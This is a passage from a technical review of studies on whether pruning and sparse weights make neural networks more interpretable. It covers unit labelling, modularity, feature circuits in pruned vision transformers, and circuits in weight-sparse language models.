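4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry the concept's label.
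5. Give the unit the label of the concept that fits best, and count the unit as interpretable if the fit exceeds a cut-off.

The fit is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled, divided by the number that are at least one of the two:

overlap = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

Here M(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x and L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. The sums run over all images that have some label of the same category. For example, suppose there are three small images and the concept is "dog":

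| Image | Marked | Labelled "dog" | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog close up | 40 | 100 | 30 | 110 |
| Dog in the distance | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Brown sofa | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 180 | 30 | 200 |

The overlap is 30/200, or 0.15. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score is above 0.04, and Frankle and Bau if it is above 0.05. These cut-offs are stricter than they look, because the method marks so few pixels that high scores are often impossible. If a colour covers 20 percent of all pixels, a unit that marks 0.5 percent of pixels, all of them in that colour, can reach only about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025. The showcase units on the project page score between 0.058 and 0.293.

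Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, using units that people could also name. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the method's labels. The method also depends on its list of concepts, so a unit that detects something absent from Broden will score badly.

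Another experiment showed that a network can be accurate without having interpretable units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of those units. A matching change in the next layer can undo the mixing exactly, so the network can still tell images apart equally well. Yet the number of distinct concepts the units detected fell by 80 percent.

Pruning might help because mixing units usually turns a sparse set of weights into a dense one. Sparsity therefore favours some arrangements of units over others, and the favoured ones could be easier to interpret.

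### Counts of units and concepts in ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing 20 percent of the weights per round and rewinding the rest to their values from early in training. (They write that they removed the weights with the "highest magnitudes", which must be a slip for "lowest", since the methods they cite remove the smallest weights.) They dissected the 2,048 units of the last group of layers, where they expected to find units that represent objects and scenes, and repeated the experiment from three random starts. Pruning individual weights does not reduce the number of units, so a pruned network could have as many interpretable units as the dense one.

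In the dense networks, around 1,000 units were interpretable, and together they detected around 200 concepts. Both counts held steady until 16.8 percent of the weights remained, the last point at which accuracy matched the dense network's. Accuracy was one percentage point lower with about 10 percent of the weights remaining, and it fell more steeply after that. Both counts declined gradually over the same range. All three runs followed this pattern.

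These results support the hypothesis that pruning leaves interpretability unchanged. The networks lost more than 80 percent of their weights without gaining interpretable units, which is evidence against the idea that removing surplus weights reveals clearer units.

Frankle and Bau also broke down the concepts by category for one run. The numbers of scene and object concepts fluctuated more than those of simpler concepts, and these high-level concepts were more likely to disappear at extreme sparsity. They suggest that this loss may be part of why accuracy falls. Alternatively, a network with too few weights may learn less of everything difficult, which would lower both accuracy and the number of high-level concepts.

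The steady counts are weaker evidence against harm than they appear, because each unit gets only its best label. Suppose the dog unit in the example starts to respond to waterfalls as well, and half of its 30 marked dog pixels move to waterfalls. Its overlap with "dog" becomes 15/215, or 0.07. The unit still counts as a dog detector, although most of its strongest responses are now to other things. Such compression would make units harder to interpret, but it may not change the number of units above 0.05. The average overlap score would be more sensitive to it.

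### Whether units keep their concepts

The number of interpretable units can stay steady even as some units lose their concepts and others gain new ones, so Frankle and Bau followed individual units from the dense network to the pruned ones. After 89 percent of the weights had been pruned, nearly 80 percent of the units that were interpretable in the dense network were still interpretable. About 70 percent of those still detected the same concept.

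Out of 1,000 interpretable units in a dense network, about 560 would keep their concept, 240 would change to a different one, and 200 would no longer match any concept well enough. About half of all units are interpretable, so roughly 50 percent of these units would stay interpretable even if interpretability in the two networks were unrelated, compared with the actual 80 percent. The 70 percent of those units that keep their concept is stronger evidence of a link, because with around 200 concepts to choose from, few units would get the same label twice by chance.

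This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a ticket resembles the dense network it came from. Paul and colleagues found error barriers between dense ImageNet networks and their tickets, but these barriers evidently don't prevent many units from detecting the same concept in both. However, more than 40 percent of the interpretable units lost or changed their concept, so a researcher who finds a car detector in a ticket cannot assume that the same unit detects cars in the dense network.

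Some of the persistence probably comes from rewinding rather than the mask, since concepts can appear early in training. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet for 300,000 steps, and object and part detectors began to emerge around step 10,000.

Some of the turnover may likewise be unrelated to pruning. Retraining the dense network from the rewind point with a different data order might also change what many units detect. Frankle and Bau did not report such a comparison, so it is unclear how many concepts were lost because weights were removed.

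They pointed out that the retraining method could matter. Rewinding lets the network learn new features suited to its smaller size, whereas fine-tuning at a low learning rate might preserve the old ones. They also expected that removing whole filters could give different results, because it leaves fewer units to represent the concepts.

### Units that become interpretable before retraining

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) reported in *Concept-Monitor* that pruning increases the number of interpretable units. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and pruned it in eight rounds, each removing 40 percent of the remaining weights, which left about 1.7 percent of the original weights. Accuracy fell from 94.32 to 91.18 percent. The share of interpretable units in the last group of layers rose over the rounds. Some units that matched no concept after the first round matched a colour after the fourth,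 while the number of texture units declined.

This looks like a contradiction of Frankle and Bau's result, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Frankle and Bau | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network and data | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
| Weights reset to | an early point in training | initialisation |
| Units scored | after retraining | before retraining |
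| Measure | overlap with labelled regions | similarity to a word's scores |
| Units in the layers examined | 2,048 | 512 |
| Weights removed per round | 20 percent | 40 percent |

The most important difference between the two studies is when they scored the units. Khan and colleagues scored them right after resetting the surviving weights to their random starting values. Only the number of zeros changed between rounds, so any new concept came from the mask alone. Frankle and Bau scored networks that had finished retraining. So a mask could make untrained units respond to colours even if the trained ticket ends up with no more interpretable units than the dense network.

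The measures differ too. Khan and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each word in a list fits each image. A unit gets the word whose scores across the images are most similar to its activations. Because CLIP-Dissect compares whole images instead of regions, as network dissection does, it can label a unit with something that tends to appear in the same images as what the unit detects. The two methods do not always agree. In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, one of three units that Khan and colleagues followed got a texture label from CLIP-Dissect and "amphitheatre" from network dissection.

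Khan and colleagues connect their result to the supermasks of Zhou and colleagues, which improve the accuracy of an untrained network. Bebchuk and Shavit's logical formulas provide a possible mechanism, since removing a weight in that setting could turn a near-code into an exact one.

But the colour units may have a simpler explanation. A unit that has lost nearly all its inputs depends on only a few channels of the layer below, and if one of these responds to red, the unit may too. A random mask of the same sparsity would have a similar effect. Khan and colleagues do not report a comparison with random masks, so their experiment shows that masking can make untrained units match concepts, but not that the match depends on which weights the mask keeps.

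### A score based on image similarity

Both methods described so far depend on a list of concepts. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) instead uses the Machine Interpretability Score, which doesn't need one. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the score.

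The score automates a test designed for people. A participant sees some images that strongly activate a unit and some that activate it weakly, then has to guess which of two new images activates it more. If the participant usually guesses right, the unit's behaviour is easy to predict from examples. In the automated version, an image-similarity model replaces the participant. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a new image q to the examples in E. The calculation is

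Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])),

where q⁺ is the new image that activates the unit strongly, q⁻ is the one that activates it weakly, and α is a constant fitted to human answers. The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. Across individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human results.

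Von Rad and Seuffert applied this score to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They removed single weights, whole output channels or whole input channels, in one or more steps, and usually trained the pruned network for 50 more epochs. They call this fine-tuning and mention no rewinding, so these networks are not lottery tickets. The correlation between the fraction removed and the average score was 0.092, which they interpret as no significant relationship.

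That agrees with Frankle and Bau but supports them only weakly. The one correlation pools several pruning methods, which could have opposite effects, and it would miss a score that first rises and then falls. The average scores also range from about 0.66 to 0.74, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found an average of about 0.91 for GoogLeNet, the highest among 835 models. The two studies apparently calculated the score differently or over different layers.

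Von Rad and Seuffert themselves doubt that the score measures the right thing. Some networks they pruned without retraining scored highly even though their accuracy was about 0.1 percent, which is chance for 1,000 categories. Their explanation is that a network that only distinguishes colours can have very predictable units and still be useless as a classifier. They also found low scores in the output layer, where each unit stands for one category and should be easy to predict. In three pruned networks, these units' scores barely correlated with how accurately the network recognised their categories.

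How long a network has trained also affects its score. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs. Its units scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of them depended on colour. This is another reason to compare Khan and colleagues' colour units with those under a random mask. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one epoch, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

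Fifty epochs of retraining could therefore change the score even without pruning. Von Rad and Seuffert trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 extra epochs, but they used it to check accuracy, which reached 72.1 percent, just below the 72.3 percent of their best pruned network. Comparing the networks' interpretability would have been more informative, especially since Zhang later found that fine-tuning an unpruned vision transformer made its units less specific to single classes.

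The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Across the 835 models, more accurate networks tended to have lower similarity scores, with a correlation of −0.54. In Frankle and Bau's experiment, the counts from network dissection fell with accuracy. A network that has lost accuracy to heavy pruning might therefore appear more interpretable by similarity score but less interpretable by network dissection.

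### Concepts that involve several units

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) report more recent evidence of harm. They applied iterative magnitude pruning to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, resetting the weights to their initial values. The dense network reached 84.15 percent accuracy, and the network with 70 percent of its weights removed reached 83.99 percent.

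The study used CRAFT, which analyses activation patterns that usually involve many units instead of scoring single units. CRAFT cuts patches from images that the network assigns to a class, records the activations for each patch, breaks these down into ten recurring patterns, and estimates how much each pattern affects the network's output. For the class "parachute", the most important pattern in the dense network corresponded to brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky. Pruning 10 or 20 percent of the weights largely preserved such patterns. From 30 percent, parachute parts increasingly appeared together with water, folded fabric and unrelated textures. At 70 percent, the top pattern still included parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant.

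Accuracy at 70 percent was almost unchanged, so if the finding is right, a network can lose clear concepts before it loses accuracy. Frankle and Bau's counts showed no such loss, though it might have gone undetected for the reason given above. However, Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and describe only one class. They also extracted a new set of patterns from each network, and two dense networks trained from different seeds might produce sets that differ just as much. Without that comparison, the result is a reason to test for mixed concepts but does not yet show that pruning causes them.

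### Heat maps of the image

Suwal and colleagues also examined saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influences the network's decision. Light pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. To test whether the highlighted pixels mattered, they removed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Maps based on simple gradients did best on this test with about 20 percent of the network pruned. Maps based on integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over a series of altered images, did best at 50 to 70 percent even though they looked noisier, so a sharper-looking map does not always show more accurately which pixels matter.

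An applied study relies on heat maps more heavily. Al Amin, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Critical Features for Deepfake Detection through the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned networks that distinguish real faces from fake ones, hoping to find out which features the task requires. On the larger of their two datasets, the accuracies in percent were:

| Network | Dense | 80 percent of weights removed |
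|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Five-layer convolutional network | 91.41 | 90.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.29 |
| XceptionNet | 96.20 | 96.11 |

Three of the four networks lost almost no accuracy. Al Amin and colleagues describe the fourth, MesoNet, as keeping about 90 percent of its accuracy. If the test set is balanced, however, guessing would be right about half the time, so MesoNet lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The published algorithm continues training from the current weights after each pruning step instead of rewinding them, so its subnetworks are pruned and fine-tuned networks rather than winning tickets in the usual sense.

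The evidence about features comes from Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activation maps by their influence on the chosen class and combines them into a heat map. Al Amin and colleagues show these heat maps on example faces for a ResNet-18 with 0, 60 and 80 percent of its weights removed. All the maps highlight similar areas around the cheek and eye, and those of the pruned networks are somewhat more concentrated.

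These maps show little more than the accuracy figures do. The pruned ResNet-18 classified faces as well as the dense one, so it would be surprising if it relied on entirely different parts of the image. Al Amin and colleagues define a numerical measure of the difference between two maps but report no values for it. They also describe the pruned networks inconsistently, in one place as keeping their focus on meaningful facial regions and in another as shifting from such features to fine-grained artefacts and inconsistencies over time. Readers cannot tell from a heat map whether a network is responding to an artefact or a facial feature, because the map shows only where the network responds. The networks also classify single frames, so they cannot detect inconsistencies over time.

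Al Amin and colleagues also transferred subnetworks from the larger dataset to the smaller one. On the smaller dataset, a ResNet-18 subnetwork with 60 percent of its weights removed reached 85.6 percent, compared with 85.3 percent for the dense network. This is better evidence that the subnetworks contain generally useful features, but it does not identify those features, and a random mask might have done nearly as well at that sparsity.

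### Designing a comparison

Researchers testing whether pruning changes units should report the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they cover at every sparsity, because a thousand interpretable units could cover 200 concepts or only 20. Also reporting the average overlap score, or the second-best label for each unit, would help detect units that have become more mixed.

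A study of whether pruning makes single units easier to interpret should also follow each unit from one pruning round to the next. To compare units across runs with different starting weights, a researcher would first have to pair them, as Adnan and colleagues did for masks.

The unpruned network used for comparison needs the same amount of training as the pruned one. Weight rewinding ensures this, because each round trains the weights only up to the original final step. Fine-tuning and learning-rate rewinding add training with every round. After four rounds of 50 epochs, for example, the unpruned network should also be trained for 200 more epochs, with the same learning rates.

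Even with weight rewinding, it is worth training a second unpruned network from the rewind point to see how many units change their concept without pruning. In Frankle and Bau's experiment, about 56 percent of the interpretable units kept their concept after heavy pruning. Pruning would account for very little of the change if 60 percent kept their concept in a second unpruned run, but for most of it if 95 percent did.

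## Whether pruning yields simpler modules and circuits

Pruning removes connections, so it could make a network easier to follow even if its individual units stay just as hard to interpret. Drawing the whole network and trying to read the diagram tests this directly.

### Drawing a whole network

A group of researchers used the lottery ticket procedure to prune a fully connected digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 units. Pruning reduced the network from 26,432 weights to 539, about 2 percent, and it still classified 90.5 percent of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with more than 95 percent before pruning. The researchers then drew the pruned network as a graph, with a point for each arithmetic operation and a line for each value passed between operations. The graph had 963 points and 1,173 lines and was still too tangled to explain much.

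Most of the lines in the diagram ran from the pixels to the first hidden layer, so the researchers replaced each first-layer unit's incoming lines with a small picture of its weights. Some of these pictures showed clear shapes, and others looked like scattered pixels. The layers above were still hard to follow.

Once pictures replace the first layer in the drawing, removing that layer's weights no longer simplifies it. The researchers therefore left that layer dense and pruned the other two layers harder. The new network kept 95 percent of its original weights, reached 93.5 percent accuracy and was much easier to read, although the individual pictures were less clear. The drawing showed, for example, that the output for the digit 2 was a constant, so the network answers "2" whenever the other nine outputs are low enough. A network with about 25,000 weights was easier to understand than one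 with 539, so the number of weights is a poor measure of readability.

The method failed on a convolutional network. Pruning left 187 weights across its four layers, and its accuracy was only 80 percent, yet the drawing for a single output, the digit 7, had 1,659 points. A single filter weight acts at every position in the image, so it can add hundreds of lines to the drawing.

### Modules in the weight graph

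A network too large to read as a whole might still divide into parts that a researcher could study one at a time. To look for such parts, Daniel Filan and colleagues, in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, treated each unit as a point in a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. They measured how well the units split into k groups X₁, …, Xₖ with the normalised cut:

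cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group Xᵢ. The volume vol(Xᵢ) adds up the connection strengths of every unit in the group, so it counts connections inside the group twice, once for each end. A low cut means most of the strength stays within groups. Dividing the cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. The best grouping is too hard to compute for large graphs, so they used spectral clustering, a standard approximation.

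Any uneven set of weights allows some grouping, so the cut needs a comparison. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, zeros included, and calculated the cut again. Suppose units a and c in one layer connect to units b and d in the next:

| Connection | Trained weights | One shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | 4 | 4 |
| a to d | 1 | 4 |
| c to b | 1 | 1 |
| c to d | 4 | 1 |
| Lowest cut with two groups | 0.40 | 1.10 |

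In the trained network, the groups {a, b} and {c, d} each have a volume of 10, of which 2 comes from connections to the other group, so the cut is 2/10 + 2/10. The shuffled network has the same four weights but no good way to divide it into groups.

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, gradually removed 90 percent of the weights during further training, and divided each network into four groups. They did not rewind the weights, so these networks are not lottery tickets. The averages over ten networks per dataset were:

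| Data | Cut | Cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the differences are consistent but small. About 47 percent of a group's connection strength leaves the group in the trained networks, compared with 50 percent after shuffling. In dense networks with random weights, the figure is around 60 percent, so most of the improvement over a random network comes from sparsity. Filan and colleagues describe the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". On CIFAR-10, half of the networks were less modular than all of their shuffled versions. Training with dropout, which randomly silences units, made the networks clearly more modular on all three datasets.

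To separate the effect of the mask from that of the weight values, they also shuffled the surviving weights among the surviving positions. In the examples they plotted from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, these shuffled networks were more modular than fully shuffled ones and less modular than the trained networks, so both the mask and the arrangement of values within it contribute to modularity.

Modularity appeared only when the network learned its training data, even if the images and labels were random. Networks that failed to learn 60,000 random images with random labels ended up no more modular than their shuffled versions. When Filan and colleagues cut the set to 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten had lower cuts than all their shuffled versions. Their average cut was 1.88, the same as on Fashion-MNIST. Local masks, by contrast, disappeared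 when Pellegrini and Biroli's network mostly memorised its training images. A modular weight graph is therefore weaker evidence than a local mask that a network has found structure in its data.

The later paper *Clusterability in Neural Networks* used twelve groups and more kinds of networks. Pruning small convolutional networks lowered their cuts, but no more than one would expect from their sparsity. On CIFAR-10, a larger convolutional network was reliably more modular than shuffled versions of itself only with both pruning and dropout. Six unpruned networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were more modular than nearly all of their shuffled versions.

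Another experiment in that paper tested whether modules follow the parts of a task. Each image contained two digits side by side. Some networks added the digits and gave the last digit of the sum, so they could process each half separately before combining the results. Other networks saw the same digit in both halves and named it. The networks that added were more modular relative to their shuffles than the networks that named the digit, but their cuts were not lower in absolute terms.

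This is some evidence that independent subtasks encourage modules, but it doesn't show what any particular module does. Zhang cites a study of convolutional networks trained to have modular weights, in which the modules were no more specialised for particular classes.

### The circuit behind one feature

A researcher who wants to know how a network detects one thing can prune away everything that does not contribute to it. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez do this in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*. They choose a feature f, usually the output of one filter in a trained convolutional network, and look for the sparse weights θ̄ that change it least over a set of images:

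minimise Σₓ |f(θ; x) − f(θ̄; x)|, with at most κ parts kept and each part of θ̄ equal to its value in θ or to 0.

The last condition rules out retraining. Unlike a lottery ticket, which learns the whole task again, a feature circuit has to reproduce one of the dense network's computations using that network's existing weights, so it is direct evidence about the dense network.

Hamblin and colleagues removed whole kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another, because each kernel is one line in a circuit diagram. They ranked the kernels by gradient scores such as SNIP's, calculated for the feature instead of the loss. In four kinds of ImageNet network, they compared each circuit's response with the original feature's response across 2,000 images. All three gradient scores preserved features better than ranking kernels by weight size. Magnitude pruning is a poor tool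 for isolating a feature because a large weight may matter to the network as a whole but hardly affect that feature.

Some of the circuits were tiny. For one filter in the third layer of AlexNet, a circuit of 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it produced responses highly correlated with the original ones. The circuit diagram suggested that the filter mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, which is much simpler than its usual visualisation implies. However, many features lost their original response at sparsities that left others almost unaffected.

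The method can also separate the computations within a unit that responds to unrelated things. One AlexNet filter responded strongly to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit from the terrier images and another from the cylinder images. At sparsities where each circuit still preserved the response to its own category, it had lost the response to the other. The two circuits used nearly the same first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, they randomly split a mixture of both kinds of image into two sets, which produced almost identical circuits. The filter therefore combines two separate computations. A unit that seems harder to interpret after pruning might also separate into distinct circuits.

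General-purpose pruning does not find such circuits in language models either. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of selecting attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. FLAP, a pruning method, scores heads by their weights and activity. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on an altered prompt and measures how the answer changes. In GPT-2 small, circuits from path patching had at least 47 percent fewer heads than those from FLAP at equal performance on five tasks. FLAP tended to remove heads that are active only for a particular kind of input. When Andersen and colleagues changed the scores to favour heads whose activity differs between the original and altered prompts, the pruned circuits became much smaller, though still larger than those from path patching.

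### Pruned vision transformers

These studies extract circuits from dense networks. Testing whether pruning makes a network's circuits simpler requires extracting circuits from both the dense and pruned versions with the same method. Zhang did this for DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

Zhang pruned the trained model with two methods, magnitude pruning and Wanda. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more epochs to recover accuracy, either on the correct labels or on the dense model's predictions. As a control, Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy of the model on the labels for two epochs.

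**Finding a class circuit.** A class circuit is a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision on whether an image shows a given class, such as an American alligator. A node is one attention component or one dimension of the activations at one of eight places in each of the model's twelve blocks, which gives 74,160 nodes in all. The circuit runs inside the full model, with every other node fixed at its average activation. To find it, Zhang gave each node a number mᵢ, kept the node if mᵢ was above zero, and used gradient descent to minimise

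error(m) + λ Σᵢ σ(mᵢ).

The first term measures how far the circuit's decisions differ from the full model's. The second is a smooth count of the nodes kept, where σ is the sigmoid function and λ sets the penalty for each node kept.

Zhang took precautions to make the circuits of different models comparable. Each circuit was trained to match its own model's decisions instead of the correct labels, because otherwise a circuit could score better by correcting the model's mistakes. Zhang also restricted layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard spread. When most nodes are fixed, the activations vary less, so layer normalisation amplifies the remaining variation and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang limited the amplification to what the full model would apply to the same image.

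The circuits also had to be equally faithful to their models, since a less accurate circuit can be smaller. Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model recognises the class in only 10 of 100 images, a circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with it 90 percent of the time but has a κ of 0. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other models' circuits until their κ matched it. This shrank the dense model's alligator circuit from 16.7 to 15.8 percent of all nodes.

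**Modular weights, unchanged circuits.** Zhang measured modularity as a gap, the cut of shuffled copies minus the cut of the real weights, using twelve groups in the feed-forward part of each block. These are the results for Wanda pruning followed by training on labels, with circuits averaged over 100 classes:

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size, share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
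| Dense | 83.7 percent | 0.27 | 15.0 percent |
| 70 percent of weights removed | 80.4 percent | 0.54 | 15.8 percent |
| 90 percent of weights removed | 61.5 percent | 1.03 | 15.8 percent |

The finetuned control had an accuracy of 81.6 percent and a gap of 0.27, so the weights became more modular because of pruning, not the extra training. However, the gap at 70 percent sparsity was only 0.33 when measured against shuffles that kept the zeros in place, which means that most of the added modularity is in the mask.

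At 70 percent sparsity, the share of connection strength that leaves a group, averaged over the twelve groups, is 4.5 percentage points lower than in a shuffled copy, compared with about 2 points in the dense model. Some of this effect probably comes from tiny groups, because the cut counts all groups equally, whatever their size. Around 40 percent of the groups in the pruned models contain less than 1 percent of a block's nodes, twice the proportion in the dense model.

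The class circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the four Wanda models than in the dense one. In a separate comparison, the finetuned control's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the dense model's, and the circuits of the model with 70 percent of its weights removed were 0.58 points larger than the control's. Finetuning therefore explains only part of the growth. Magnitude pruning to 70 percent enlarged the circuits more than Wanda did, by 2.12 points.

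The circuits did not become more separate either. Zhang counted the nodes that appear in at least 90 percent of a model's class circuits. Relative to circuit size, this shared core was about as large at 70 percent sparsity as in the dense model, and about 11 percent larger at 90 percent sparsity.

By weight count instead of node count, the pruned models' circuits were much smaller than the dense model's, but slightly less so than random removal of weights would make them. They contained about 3 times fewer weights at 70 percent sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90 percent, while removing the same fractions at random would reduce the weights in any set of nodes by factors of 3.3 and 10. As a share of the surviving weights, the pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's.

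The evidence that pruning does not shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Pruned models are fragile, and a fragile model needs more nodes to withstand circuit extraction. When Zhang fixed a random tenth of the nodes at their averages, the dense model kept 76 percent of its accuracy, the Wanda models at 70 percent sparsity kept about half, and those at 90 percent kept almost none. When Zhang replaced the removed nodes with their activations on other images instead of their averages, the circuits at 70 percent sparsity were still larger than the dense model's, but those at 90 percent were no longer clearly larger. None of the alternative settings clearly reduced circuit size.

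Even the dense model's circuits are far too large to read, with 15 percent of the nodes, or about 11,000. A stronger penalty on circuit size halved them to 7.5 percent, but the pruned models' circuits were still larger under the same penalty.

Zhang also examined single units, sparse autoencoder features, and image heat maps. Finetuning alone changed most of these measures at least as much as pruning to 70 percent did. Heat maps seemed to improve with pruning on a pixel-removal test like the one Suwal and colleagues used. But pruned models also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, and the maps' advantage over random order almost vanished at 90 percent sparsity. Pruned models' greater sensitivity to deleted pixels may therefore also explain part of Suwal and colleagues' result.

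### Uneven damage across classes

A circuit's size matters only if the circuit contains what the model relies on. To test this, Zhang removed 70 percent of the model's weights at once, without further training. Then, for one class at a time, Zhang restored some of the removed weights between nodes of that class's dense circuit and measured how much of the class's lost log-probability returned. For comparison, Zhang restored the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or between random nodes.

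Restoring a class's own circuit undid 93 percent of the total damage from Wanda and 81 percent of the damage from magnitude pruning. The alternatives undid at most 42 percent. The alligator class was damaged most. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent, then returned to 92 percent when only its circuit was restored. Restoring weights chosen by the best of five scores for importance to a class undid about 65 percent of the damage. The circuits therefore contain much of what each class depends on, even though they are too large to interpret.

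Zhang also cites earlier work showing that pruning harms some classes, groups and unusual examples much more than others, which can make a pruned model unfair even if its average accuracy looks acceptable. In DeiT-III, Wanda pruning to 90 percent lowered accuracy on a class by 20 percentage points on average. Classes with larger dense circuits tended to lose more, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Wanda and magnitude pruning mostly harmed the same classes.

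Larger circuits may belong to classes that were already difficult for the dense model. Some association remained after Zhang controlled for six known factors, including the model's uncertainty about the class and its accuracy before pruning. But adding circuit size to those factors clearly improved predictions for new classes only with magnitude pruning. Small losses are also hard to measure with 50 test images per class. At 70 percent sparsity, pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes only about as much as finetuning alone did.

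### Language models trained with sparse weights

Results are much more encouraging for networks that are sparse throughout most of their training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. As in iterative hard thresholding, they kept the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero, so a removed weight could return. The fraction kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. In most parts of the network, they also set three quarters of the activations to zero.

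They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used learned masks, much like those Zhang later adopted, to search for the smallest circuit that reached a target error. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes of the circuit.

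The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

In a task about nested lists, the circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This led to the prediction that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A confirmed prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count.

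Gao and colleagues estimate that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

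However, the extraction method can produce misleading circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size on three tasks in simple English. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, though the model had never learned this rule. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

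In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second name. Many circuits apparently did so, because they nearly always failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right in 81 percent of those cases. Drori also found that normalisation amplified the few remaining nodes, and that freezing it at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. Zhang's limit on amplification addresses this problem.

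Drori fixed removed nodes at zero instead of at their average values. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori thinks it may have made them less faithful. The criticism applies to the method of finding circuits and does not show whether sparse training simplifies the model itself. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether individual weights make sense across all the training text, so it does not rely on a single task.

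### Why the two results differ

Some of the difference comes from what each study counted. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that sparse weights imply sparse circuits if one takes the network's own units and channels as its features. This is true of the connections between features, since few weights mean few connections, but a decision can still involve many features. Zhang's pruned models had fewer connections but no fewer nodes. If Gao and colleagues had counted only edges in a model with the same nodes as before, their 16-fold reduction could have come simply from having fewer weights. But Drori counted nodes and usually found fewer of them in the sparse models, so edge counting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

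The way circuits are extracted could also affect the comparison. Gao and colleagues trained their circuits to give the correct answers and did not limit amplification. Zhang found that both choices affect comparisons between dense and pruned models. Drori proposes repeating the comparison of sparse and dense language models with a more faithful extraction method, which would show how much of the 16-fold difference remains.

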